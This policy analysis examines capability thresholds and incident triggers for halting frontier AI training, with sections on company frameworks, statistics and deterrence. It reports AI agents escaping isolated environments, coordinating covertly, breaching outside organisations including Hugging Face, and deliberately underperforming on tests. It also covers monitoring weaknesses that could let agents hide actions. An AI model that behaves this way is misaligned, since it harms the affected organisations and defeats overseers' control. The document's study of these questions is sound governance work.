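Text is never fully predictable, so some loss will always remain, and nobody knows how much. Suppose the minimum is 1.0. A model that improves from a loss of 2.0 to 1.5 removes half its avoidable loss, and its perplexity falls from 7.4 to 4.5. A later model that improves from 1.2 to 1.1 also removes half its avoidable loss, but its perplexity falls only from 3.3 to 3.0. Pachocki expects that near the minimum, smaller reductions in perplexity will bring larger increases in intelligence. If so, and if states spaced their limits evenly, each step would allow a bigger increase in ability than the one before.

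Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes someone at METR who isn't sure it is the right measure for pacing AI but thinks it is much better than counting computation, because a large part of the recent acceleration comes from using computation more efficiently.

### Company safety frameworks

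The largest collection of measurable wording is in the AI companies' own safety frameworks. Anthropic published one in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 spread the practice to other developers. The companies pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", "would be deemed intolerable". The thresholds therefore apply to the risk that remains after safeguards. A model's capabilities can become far more dangerous without crossing a threshold if its developer adds enough protection.

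Most frameworks combine four elements. OpenAI's rules on biology show how they fit together:

- **Domain:** biological and chemical weapons.
- **Level:** High, meaning that the model could help people with a basic technical background to create known threats.
- **Test:** a set of evaluations, one of which has an indicative threshold of 80 percent.
- **Safeguard:** security controls during development and protections against misuse before release.

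When GPT-Rosalind-6 passed that threshold in October 2026, OpenAI restricted access to it, but nobody stopped training. A treaty could borrow the first three elements and replace the safeguard with a halt. The organisers of the Global Call similarly write that the companies' definitions of critical capabilities would need to be harmonised and strengthened.

Borrowing the companies' thresholds would bring in several weaknesses. Each company chooses its own domains, and OpenAI dropped persuasion in the same year that Google DeepMind added it. Each company also interprets its own wording. OpenAI's Critical level for hacking requires a model to work without human intervention. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level, it described the model as working "without a person guiding each step". Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026)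 had paraphrased the requirement as "little or no human guidance". A model that needs help at every tenth step fails the original requirement but arguably fits the other two descriptions. OpenAI's finding was cautious in this case, but a company that wanted to avoid a halt could insist on the strict wording.

Companies can also revise their frameworks whenever they like. In August, OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A company has the most to gain from moving a threshold when its models are approaching it, though there are also good reasons to update a document that dates largely from 2023.

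### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The most important revision so far is Anthropic's. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Because that commitment covered training, it was closer to a halt trigger than anything governments have signed. According to GovAI, the old policy set capability levels, matched each with required protections, and included a commitment to pause.

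Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, opens with recommendations for the whole industry. The part that applies to Anthropic itself consists mainly of a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which go to outside reviewers. One appendix contains commitments related to competitors, and another has notes on the old safety levels.

Anthropic said it made the change partly because its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. If so, a company that had spent more than two years writing and applying such thresholds still found it hard to tell whether a model had reached one. Treaty drafters could have the same problem, although Anthropic is not a neutral source because it has an interest in avoiding a pause.

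People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that the old text stated very clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that making the promise depend on what competitors do was a massive change. The summary of version 2.2 supports the commenter because its opening sentence makes no exception for competitors, though the full policy may contain exceptions that the summary omits.

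Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Some of the changes in between added checks on the company's judgment. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But a treaty would not really bind a state that could rewrite its obligations this often without asking the other members.

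The Future Society records two ideas from the London workshop that would make such rules harder to get around. Developers could make tamper-proof commitments about a model's capabilities and limits before release. Governments could also set the thresholds and license independent certifiers to judge whether a model meets them, and a developer whose model failed could lose its licence to operate. This would separate the people who write the rule from those who apply it. But certifiers would have a reason to be lenient if developers chose and paid them.

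### Turning the Beijing cyberattack line into a test

The IDAIS line on cyberattacks applies to any system "able to autonomously execute" attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm. Before anyone could halt training on the basis of this line, negotiators would have to settle at least five points:

1. **Autonomy.** Suppose a person tells the model which network to attack and what to achieve, and then gives no further help. If the model also had to choose its own target, the halt would come later.
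2. **Size of harm.** Suppose "serious" means $10 million. A simulated attack costs nobody anything, so experts would have to estimate in advance what losing control of the network would cost a real company. At $10 billion, the testers would need to simulate something like a major bank.
3. **Test setting.** AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, is a suitable candidate if the experts put the loss at $10 million or more. The rule would also have to fix the time and the number of tokens allowed, and say whether anyone defends the network.
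4. **Safeguards.** The Beijing line concerns what a system is able to do, so testers should switch them off. This choice has a large effect. If a model succeeded in 60 percent of attempts but its safeguards blocked 91.5 percent of requests, it would complete only about 5 percent with the safeguards on.
5. **Success rate.** The word "able" could mean that the model succeeds once, or that it succeeds more often than not.

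An inspector could apply a draft trigger such as "States shall halt frontier training when a model, with its safeguards off and no human help after the first instruction, takes full control of the designated network in more than half of ten attempts."

The start date of a halt can depend on the success rate required to trigger it. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 a month later. A halt triggered by any success would have started in April, a month earlier than one that required success in more than half of attempts.

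A confidence interval shows how far chance could explain the difference between the two results. For an observed success rate p in n attempts, one standard formula for the 95 percent confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The interval runs from about 11 to 60 percent for 3 successes in 10, and from about 31 to 83 percent for 6 in 10. These intervals overlap, so both versions could have had the same true success rate, and the month's difference could be due to luck alone.

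The wording could allow for this uncertainty, but then the date of the halt would depend on who has to prove what:

| Condition for a halt | April: 3 of 10 | May: 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Any success | Halt | Halt |
| More than half of the attempts succeed | No halt | Halt |
| Testers are confident that the true rate is above half | No halt | No halt |
| The developer cannot show that the true rate is below half | Halt | Halt |

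More attempts would help. If the model succeeded in 60 of 100, the interval would run from about 50.2 to 69.1 percent, just enough to show that the true rate was above half. AISI estimates that each attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so 100 would cost around $8,500, far less than halting training by mistake.

The number of attempts matters even more if a single success is enough to trigger a halt. A model with a true success rate of 2 percent has an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and an 87 percent chance in 100 attempts. A developer could avoid a halt by testing less, so the rule would have to fix the number of attempts.

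The draft also leaves out a great deal. A model that stole from thousands of bank accounts by tricking people into revealing their passwords might cross the Beijing line without being able to complete the attack on The Last Ones. As a compromise, the Global Call's organisers kept a general ban on the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, and added three things it must cover "at minimum": mass password theft by novices using AI, fully autonomous attacks on hardened infrastructure, and finding and exploiting zero-days in a way that "systematically outpaces" defenders' repairs. These examples give testers somewhere to start, and "at minimum" leaves room for unlisted attacks, but the organisers attached no numbers to the examples.

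### How concrete each trigger is

The table below grades the most concrete wording available for each trigger or limit. No row combines a clear definition, a test that outsiders can run, a number and an international halt. Automated AI research comes close, because OpenAI defines the ability, attaches a number and promises to halt. But the promise binds only OpenAI, and outsiders would need its internal data to check the number. Cyberattacks have good outside tests but no number. That gap would be the easiest to fill, since AISI could set a success rate for attacks on a network it has already built. Power seeking would need the most work, because negotiators would first have to agree on what the term means.

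| Trigger and source of wording | Defined ability | Existing test | Number attached | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication (IDAIS) | Partly; mixes ability with permission | Yes | No | Developers must show that their systems will not cross the line |
| Automated AI research (OpenAI, Critical) | Yes | Partly; relies on company data | Five times the 2024 pace | OpenAI halts its own development |
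| Power seeking (IDAIS) | No; "unduly" is open | Partly | No | Developers must show that their systems will not cross the line |
| Deception of testers (IDAIS) | Partly; "consistently" is open | Partly | No | Developers must show that their systems will not cross the line |
| Biological and chemical weapons (OpenAI, Critical) | Partly | Partly; the laboratory trial covered only beginners | No | OpenAI halts its own development |
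| Cyberattacks (OpenAI, Critical) | Partly; "many" and "hardened" are open | Yes | No | OpenAI halts its own development |
| Persuasion (Google) | Partly | Yes | No | Google adds safeguards before release |
| General ability (Pachocki) | No; measures prediction | Yes, but outsiders cannot check the results | Not yet | Developers wait at each limit until monitoring improves |
| Superintelligence (MIRI) | Partly | No safe test | Only for training compute, 10²⁴ FLOP | States prohibit it from the start |

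## Tests, real incidents and whether the lines have been crossed

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations several times, so some of the evidence about the proposed triggers now comes from incidents rather than tests. These break-ins are harder to dismiss than test results, in which a government that doesn't want a halt can nearly always find a flaw.

### Why an event might work better than a test

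Scholefield and colleagues write that researchers generally regard evaluating AI models as an immature science, or even an "art", and that policymakers may not know what a result means. Real incidents need less interpretation. If agents have already entered a company's servers, nobody has to estimate how a score on a simulated network would carry over to a real one.

An incident can also involve a model that its developer never intended to release, which a rule requiring tests before release would not cover. OpenAI traces the attack on Hugging Face to such a model, one of several research models it began training in May and June.

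Incidents also seem to prompt governments to act. In September, the President of the Republic of Finland published a call for control that mentions AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and exploiting vulnerabilities. Five days earlier, the UN's António Guterres had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The Beijing scientists had warned about autonomous cyberattacks two and a half years before that, when they had no comparable incident to cite. Hindustan Times reports that the 22 leaders also pointed to warnings from scientists and technology executives, so the incidents were probably not the only reason for the call.

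### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. METR later counted about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, and found that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of the training environments involved, but the agents set up a message board anyway. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure, and the company shut down a service it used for training.

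Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of them as early as April. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches, and another incident involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access.

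There have been many more incidents than those listed here. By 23 October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). None of the disclosed incidents is known to have killed anyone or caused damage on the scale that proposals for a halt are meant to prevent.

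A count of incidents does not show how often agents misbehave, because few people outside the companies know how many tasks the agents carried out. AISI has published both numbers for its own tests, in which it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. If no run contained more than one, agents did something unsanctioned in about 16 percent of runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10 to 23 percent. That rate applies to AISI's tests, not to ordinary office work.

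### Problems with waiting for an event

A halt that begins after an incident comes too late for its victims. Supporters can answer that small incidents usually come before large ones, as they do in aviation. If one in 100 serious AI incidents were catastrophic, and incidents were independent, governments would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing at least 50 lesser ones first. If the proportion were one in five, the first serious incident would have a 20 percent chance of being catastrophic. Nobody knows the true proportion. A misaligned model that expected people to stop it after a minor incident would also have a reason to avoid causing one until it could do something irreversible.

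An incident may also reflect a company's security more than its model. Suppose one developer's model tries to leave its test environment in 1 percent of runs, and the isolation fails once in 10 attempts. A second developer's model tries in 10 percent of runs, but the isolation fails only once in 1,000 attempts. The first model escapes once in 1,000 runs and the second once in 10,000. An event trigger would probably catch the first developer, although the second has the more dangerous model.

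Configuration errors contributed to Anthropic's breaches and to OpenAI's September escape, so this objection has some force. But a model also has to exploit the error. In July, OpenAI described a new model that would try repeatedly to reach a goal over a long period. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for ways to act outside its test environment. Isolation that was good enough for the earlier models might fail with the new one, even if the company was no more careless than before.

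The public may also learn about events late, or not at all. Anthropic disclosed its earliest breaches about three months after they happened. If disclosure could lead to a halt, companies would have a strong reason to wait longer or to describe an incident as a minor technical fault. Victims don't have that reason, and Hugging Face announced the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. But a victim may not notice an intrusion or be able to tell which company's model was behind it.

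States could set the trigger at a near miss instead, such as an agent reaching any outside system it had no permission to use. The halt could then start before serious harm occurred. But it would have started in the spring of 2026 over incidents that did limited damage, and it would have depended on Anthropic reporting them promptly.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026.

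| Company | What stopped | What preceded it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A service used for training | Agents compromised its research infrastructure | From 20 July; some work later resumed |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Hugging Face attack and early findings about Astra's cyber ability | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier run | Hugging Face attack and early findings about Astra's cyber ability | Until 28 August |
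| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Breaches at three organisations | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Escape of 20 September | 11 days |

OpenAI's summer pause covered training and also stopped its frontier models from running code in research clusters or using tools that could reach the internet. The company assessed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. Help Net Security reports that the new security requirements caused significant costs and delays, but OpenAI wrote that the pause "did not halt all research".

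The September pause has ended. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, so outsiders relying on its announcements would have found out three weeks late. Under a treaty, inspectors would need to know the same day training resumed.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut models down. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool used by popular web software, so the exercise also helped people outside the company.

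It is less reassuring that these routes were still there after OpenAI had spent part of the summer strengthening the same kind of defences. It had judged those defences good enough to restart its largest run less than a month before the September escape. After the second overhaul, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a more difficult route. METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, had separately found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes when they reported this in October.

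These pauses show that a company can stop frontier training at short notice and start again. They are much weaker evidence that an international halt would work, because each company decided for itself when to stop and when it had done enough to resume, and no competitor had to stop with it. The September pause also lasted only 11 days, which is 6 to 9 percent of GPT-6 Astra's training time if Fithian's estimate of four to six months is right.

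Incidents also contributed more to the pauses than capability tests did. Astra's cyber ability was a factor in August, but OpenAI's shutdown in July and its pause in September followed security failures. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard. That condition would cover a dangerous capability, a bad incident or a failed monitor, but the company decides what counts as sufficient.

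### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée Palace with about 50 participants, many by video. The resulting declaration, known as the Paris call, has separate provisions on reporting incidents and on pausing models.

The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", which would cover many near misses. But this wording does not oblige a company to report anything, and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments made a firmer promise to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers. Those channels could matter a great deal under an event trigger, since an employee may be the only person willing to reveal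 an incident that the company wants to keep quiet.

In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, developers commit to mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. "Within their control" excludes copies that other people have downloaded, and presumably any copy that has escaped.

The declaration therefore contains both parts of an event trigger but does not connect them, as it could have by requiring developers to pause training after an incident of a given severity. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* notes that the declaration has no sanctions or binding deadlines, and gives no international authority the power to order a suspension. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, adds that the signatories have no common risk limits. CeSIA thinks the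 declaration lacks effective enforcement.

The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. According to the Canadian page, the declaration is open to new endorsements and still being updated, which probably explains the additions. That does not explain why Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is among the ten companies on the Canadian list but not the nine on the Dutch one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on both lists. The Canadian page also names four civil society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero.

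The wording also changed slightly. In the Canadian version, the participants see an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add verification, which any halt would depend on.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, so Washington was at least willing to discuss the subject. BetaKit questions how effective the commitments can be without the two countries that lead the AI race. Even among the participating governments, Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews (2026). Britain's Andy Burnham said he would put AI at the forefront of discussions at the G20, which includes the United States and China, when Britain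 holds the presidency in 2027.

The French presidency described the declaration as the first to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). This somewhat overstates its novelty, since 20 companies had already signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

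### Which triggers the models of 2026 have met

All of the proposed triggers have been met on a loose reading, so a halt would be due if governments had adopted them that way. On a strict reading, only the cyberattack trigger has been met, and that judgment relies mainly on OpenAI's own assessment.

| Trigger | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | **Met.** Installs a working copy when told to | **Not met.** Gets its own weights and machines, and survives attempts to remove it |
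| Automated AI research | **Probably met.** Makes progress about twice as fast | **Not met.** Does all the research, or makes progress five times as fast |
| Power seeking | **Met.** Takes access that nobody authorised | **Not shown.** Gathers lasting power for its own ends |
| Deception of testers | **Met.** Can hide an ability when told to | **Not shown.** Reliably misleads its developers unprompted |
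| Biological and chemical weapons | **Met.** Developers treat it as able to help people with basic training | **Not met.** Can develop new weapons or replace leading specialists |
| Cyberattacks | **Met.** Takes over a small, undefended network | **Met, according to OpenAI.** Attacks hardened systems without human help |
| Persuasion | **Met.** Outperforms experts in text conversations | **Not met.** Gets almost anyone to act against their own interests |
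| Serious incident | **Met.** Breaks into a real organisation | **Not met.** Causes mass deaths or more than $10 billion in damage |

The real incidents add little to the laboratory evidence on replication. Agents reached systems that were supposed to be closed to them, but nobody appears to have reported that a frontier model copied its own weights to an outside system and kept the copy running.

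**AI research.** Whether this line has been crossed on a loose reading depends on METR's estimate for Anthropic, which could be too high or too low. The answer on a strict reading is clearer, because agents at OpenAI rarely did high-level planning, even though their success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty.

**Power seeking.** The strongest evidence so far is that hundreds of agents joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. This case avoids the objection that testers had told the model to misbehave. But METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation was scored. If so, they took access to get a better score and may have had no further use for it. Under a strict definition that wouldn't count as power seeking, though one could reply that the agents still intruded on Hugging Face, whatever their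 aim, and that a more capable system pursuing a score might take much more.

**Deception.** The verdict under the loose reading is based on GPT-6 Astra's deliberate underperformance in tests. It is almost impossible to confirm that the strict reading has been met, because testers see only the deceptions that fail. METR and Redwood found a monitoring weakness that gave agents an opportunity to hide their actions, but this does not show that they took it.

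**Weapons.** OpenAI and Anthropic have both placed models at their lower biological thresholds, partly as a precaution. On a loose reading, the companies' own classifications therefore mean that the line has been crossed. If states instead required a laboratory trial showing that a model makes beginners much more successful, even the lower threshold would remain unmet, because the only large trial used 2025 models and found no clear effect.

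**Cyberattacks.** OpenAI declared Astra Critical, and AISI's results on a hardened network support the same conclusion, although those tests had no active defenders. The July attack did involve a working company, but the agents were not stealthy enough to escape the company's notice. A negotiator who insisted on the Beijing wording would also need to know whether the attack caused "serious financial losses".

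**Persuasion.** The loose verdict comes from text conversations whose effect on political opinions mostly faded within months.

Dozens of models had passed the training limit in MIRI's draft before the draft appeared, but nobody has shown a system that meets its definition of superintelligence. MIRI deliberately set the training limit low, so passing it is no evidence that the danger has arrived.

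### Lines set too low, or warnings ignored

People who think the lines were too low can point out that models have crossed many of them without a catastrophe. Fudan's replication test and the comparison with expert persuaders would each have triggered a halt despite little evidence of serious danger. On this view, the incidents of 2026 are a reason for better isolation and monitoring, which the companies have started to provide, and governments should raise the thresholds before tying a halt to them.

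The opposing view is that the lines worked as warnings but nobody acted on them in time. The Beijing scientists put autonomous cyberattacks on their list in March 2024. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and in September OpenAI released a model it had placed at its own highest cyber level. On this view, if people treat each crossed line as proof that it was too low, no capability will ever trigger a halt.

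The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence for the first view than it seems. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that crossing a line brings a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each year and that it brings none. After one year without a catastrophe, their probability for the dangerous case should fall only from 50 to about 49 percent. After ten such years, it should still be about 37 percent. Governments can therefore learn very little about whether a line was in the right place from a year or two without a catastrophe after it is crossed.

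The second view is also only partly supported. The incidents support it for cyberattacks and, to some extent, for power seeking, because agents did roughly what those lines were meant to warn about. They give no comparable support for the lines on replication or persuasion. The companies didn't entirely ignore the warnings, either. OpenAI held back its largest run, and both companies paused some of their work, though they resumed within weeks.

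Better incident data could settle part of the disagreement. If agents escaped their environments less often per million runs as models improved, the companies' safeguards would be keeping up and there would be a good case for higher thresholds. If the rate rose despite stronger isolation, it would be hard to argue that the thresholds were merely too low. Calculating that rate would require developers to report near misses and the number of runs, including for models they never release.

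## Military value as an obstacle to a halt

Better incident data could convince a government that a threshold was in the right place, but the government might still refuse to stop training because it wanted the capability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) raises this objection to any voluntary halt that begins when a model shows a hazardous capability such as hacking. It argues that militaries want those capabilities, so each side would suspect the other of secret work and keep training.

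States lose the most by halting once a model has met the trigger, and some lose more than others. The country that trained the model keeps it during the halt, while its rival has to stop trying to build an equivalent. If a halt had begun when OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026, China would have had to accept being the country without such a model.

### What each trigger is worth to a state

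Military value is a larger obstacle for some triggers than for others. The rough ranking below runs from the capability governments probably want most to the behaviour they want least.

| Trigger | Value to a government | Danger to that government |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Very high; could widen a lead in everything else | Very high; people may lose control of the process |
| Cyberattacks | High; spying, and attacks on infrastructure in wartime | Moderate; high if a model attacks on its own initiative |
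| Persuasion | Moderate; propaganda at home and abroad | Moderate; the model's developer could influence the government too |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Low for help to beginners; higher for new weapons | High; terrorists could attack any country |
| Autonomous replication | Low; perhaps useful in malware | High; nobody could recall the copies |
| Power seeking | Almost none | High |
| Deception of testers | Almost none | High; it could hide all the other dangers |

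There is already evidence that governments value the cyber capability. In March 2026, China protested about reports that the US Department of War was discussing with AI companies how to automate reconnaissance of Chinese power facilities, so that it could attack the facilities in a conflict. The state newspaper China Daily covered the protest in *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms* (Zhao, 2026). American analysts have similar worries about China. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) writes that Chinese models can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations and that no Chinese company could refuse to help the state.

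Remler also wants Washington to judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. A halt trigger would need the same kind of measurement. But he would use the results for security warnings and coordination with allies, and none of his six recommendations is a halt.

Automated AI research may have even greater military value. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working around the clock, each 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a country could fit a decade of AI development into a year. They think the first country to do this might stay ahead for years, but would probably lose control of the process without strong new safeguards.

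Some fear that officials would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was losing to a rival. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10 percent risk is about 33,000 times as high.

### When two rivals would both halt

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to halt. If only one continues, it gains a lead worth 40 points and the other loses 40. Each would lose 1,000 points in a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe is 10 percent if only one country continues, 12 percent if both do, and zero if both halt. A country that continues alone therefore expects 40 − 0.10 × 1,000 = −60 points.

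| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −140, B: −60 |
| **A continues** | A: −60, B: −140 | A: −120, B: −120 |

If country B halts, country A does better by halting too. If B continues, A does better by continuing, because if it halted alone it would still face most of the danger and would also fall behind. Both countries therefore halt if each is confident that the other will.

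Now suppose B thinks the danger is only a tenth as large, while A still believes the original figures. B expects to gain 30 points by continuing alone. If A continues, B expects to lose 12 points by continuing and 50 by halting. B therefore continues whatever A does. A expects this and continues too, so one sceptical government is enough to prevent the halt. If a lead is worth 40 points, a government will halt only if it puts the danger above 4 percent, even when it is certain its rival will halt.

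The halt can also fail when both governments believe in the danger but can't see what the other is doing. Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B secretly continues. A does better by halting if:

140q < 60(1 − q) + 120q

This is true when q is below 75 percent, so a country that puts the danger at 10 percent can tolerate a lot of doubt about its rival. If it puts the danger at 5 percent, or 6 percent when both continue, the limit falls to 25 percent. A government that fears AI less therefore needs better inspections. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and sets the lower goal of making cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that complying is the rational choice.

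### Telling civilian from military AI

Inspections would be easier if a military training run looked different from a civilian one. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that having both civilian and military uses isn't in itself the obstacle to arms control, since almost all technology has both. States have agreed to limits on rockets, aircraft and warships, which all have civilian counterparts.

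In their account, the obstacle is how much information inspectors need. When a weapon is hard to tell apart from its civilian counterpart, inspectors need more intrusive access to detect a violation. If the technology is also used throughout a country's economy and armed forces, that access can expose other secrets.

A frontier AI model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an enemy's power grid, and nobody outside the data centre could tell which purpose the developer had in mind. To find out, an inspector would need the kind of inside access that companies already limit to protect their secrets.

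The Chemical Weapons Convention gives more reason for optimism, because governments let international inspectors into commercial factories even though chemicals have many civilian uses. However, those inspectors have a list of substances to look for, and a country can give up nerve gas without giving up its chemical industry.

A compute limit like MIRI's also avoids part of the problem, because it applies regardless of a run's purpose and inspectors need to learn only the run's size. A capability trigger increases the difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe describe, because testers have to examine the model itself.

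Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could one day inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility was complying, though they call the idea speculative. Such an inspector would be of little use if the trigger for the halt was AI systems' ability to deceive their testers.

### Sabotage as an alternative to a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to stop each other by threatening to disable any project that comes close to giving one country dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could escalate in stages:

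1. Spies find out what the rival's project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage a training run, so that the model turns out worse than expected.
3. Open cyberattacks disable cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Missiles or other weapons hit the data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

A government that expects sabotage has less reason to start a dangerous project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrent already exists, because nobody can defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. The researchers propose making the standoff safer by agreeing on what each stage of escalation means, placing data centres far from cities, and allowing enough inspection that rivals can leave ordinary AI services alone.

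The threat could work even on a government that isn't worried about AI. In the example, B expected to gain 30 points by continuing alone when it thought the danger was 1 percent. If B also expects an 80 percent chance that A will disable its project, and would lose 20 points if that happened, its expected result is 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 20 = −10, so it halts.

But B has to believe that A would carry out the threat, which is most credible when it comes from the government that fears AI most. If A also thinks the danger is small, it could resume training and lose 12 points, so it would attack only if it expected to lose less than that from retaliation. If A believes the original figures, it would lose 120 points by joining the race, and it would risk far more retaliation to avoid that loss.

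Critics have found several problems with using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence needs clear red lines that states can monitor and have communicated to each other, such as training a model with a certain level of advanced cyber ability. Sabotage therefore needs a well-worded trigger as much as a treaty does, and a mistaken test result could lead to an attack. Security at the leading projects would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to get in. It is unclear whether sabotage would keep working after the first attempt, or whether leaders would order it at all, since most past sabotage took place during wars.

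*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence has an advantage over racing because it slows both sides. However, it warns that developers may learn to protect their projects from hackers and insiders, leaving only the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. This weakens their claim that deterrence can work without lengthy treaty negotiations, because states would have to negotiate and verify this agreement too.

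They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They think the risk of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections, so the threat could eventually lead to the verified agreement that a halt requires.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments talked about AI repeatedly in 2026, but neither publicly proposed a halt. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to a new round of safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, officials proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). One government could learn through such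 a channel that a trigger had been met, but neither has promised to stop anything in response.

The US government's main domestic step is also voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed in December. The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. The controls are supposed to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a sensible response to the year's incidents. None of the milestones requires a company to stop training when a model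 reaches a particular capability.

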